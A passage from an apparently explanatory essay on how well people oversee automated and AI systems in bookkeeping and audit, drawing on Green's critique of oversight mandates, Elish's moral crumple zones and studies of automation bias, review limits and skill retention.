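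Regulators' guidance on AI has so far concentrated on the auditors' own tools. In July 2024 the Board's staff reported on conversations with audit firms, which said that they used generative AI mostly for administration and research and that people remained responsible for the work. In June 2025 Britain's Financial Reporting Council published guidance on how to document an AI tool used in an audit. It also reviewed the six largest firms and found that they had procedures for approving automated tools but didn't formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality.

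### Oversight that protects the system

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined about forty policies that prohibited decisions made solely by a computer, required officials to keep their discretion, or required "meaningful" human input. All of them assumed that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but the evidence he reviewed suggests that they mostly can't, because they follow bad advice and override good advice.

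Green's more serious charge is that oversight rules legitimise systems that governments shouldn't be using. Suppose a benefits office buys a program that wrongly flags many honest claimants as fraudsters. When the claimants complain, the office can reply that a caseworker makes every final decision. The rule protects the program from criticism without making it more accurate, and the vendor and the officials who bought the program can blame the caseworker.

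Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied how this blame gets assigned. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. She argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator protects the system by taking the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went off when the system sent a valve the signal to close. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it had stuck open.

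Elish's concern complements the worry about a responsibility gap, in which nobody is properly responsible. In a crumple zone, the wrong person appears responsible. A bookkeeper who has to approve 2,000 of an agent's entries in a day is at high risk of this, because the audit trail will show her name beside each entry but not that she had about fifteen seconds to look at it.

The operator is sometimes at fault as well. In 2018 an Uber test car running self-driving software killed a pedestrian in Arizona. American accident investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and done too little about their tendency to become complacent. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. Uber had given her the kind of monitoring job that Bainbridge had warned people do badly.

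One reasonable reply to Green is that much of the research he relies on concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, where an official can't look up the right answer. A bookkeeper, by contrast, can check the invoice. The experienced accountants in Choi and Xie's study also stepped in more often when the software's confidence was low, so oversight by people who know the subject isn't hopeless. And a claimant might be worse off with no caseworker at all.

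Green wants an agency to justify using the algorithm, show evidence that its planned form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the system. He doesn't propose removing the caseworker. These requirements seem right for a benefits office but would be excessive for a small firm's bookkeeping. The firm's owner could still ask the vendor how often users catch the software's mistakes.

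### Designs that might help

A rule can limit how much one person has to review, as the United States has done for technicians who examine cervical smears for signs of cancer. After newspapers reported in the 1980s that overworked technicians were missing cancers, regulators set a maximum of 100 slides per person per day. They also required laboratories to recheck at least a tenth of the slides they had judged normal. Because other requirements changed at the same time, the limit's own effect is hard to measure, but it does address real authority. A reviewer whose workload doubles can't simply check twice as much, so a limit on hourly approvals of an agent's entries would force the firm to hire more reviewers or slow the agent down.

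Requiring people to justify their decisions can also help, depending on what they have to justify. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students do a simulated flight task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Students who knew they would have to account for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors from relying on the aid. Accountability for other parts of the task didn't have the same benefit. Asking reviewers only about their daily totals is therefore unlikely to improve their checking. A compulsory "reason" box may not help either if reviewers can paste the agent's explanation into it.

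Another approach is to make people think before they see the answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with 199 people who chose ingredients to make meals healthier, helped by a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to either decide for themselves first, wait for the AI's suggestion, or ask for it. They followed fewer of its wrong suggestions than people who immediately received a suggestion with an explanation. But participants tended to dislike the designs that helped most, and the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy thinking hard. An office that introduced such a design would probably have to defend it against complaints.

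The evidence on preserving practice comes mostly from aviation. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested sixteen airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with various parts of the automation switched off. The pilots still flew mostly well by hand, even though they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

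If accountants are similar, occasionally dividing 12,000 by 60 won't keep a bookkeeper in practice. She would do better to work through five new invoices a month before opening the agent's entries. For each one, she would decide whether the item is a repair or a machine, how long it will last, and how the tax rules treat it. Comparing her answers with the agent's would also give the firm a small independent check on both.
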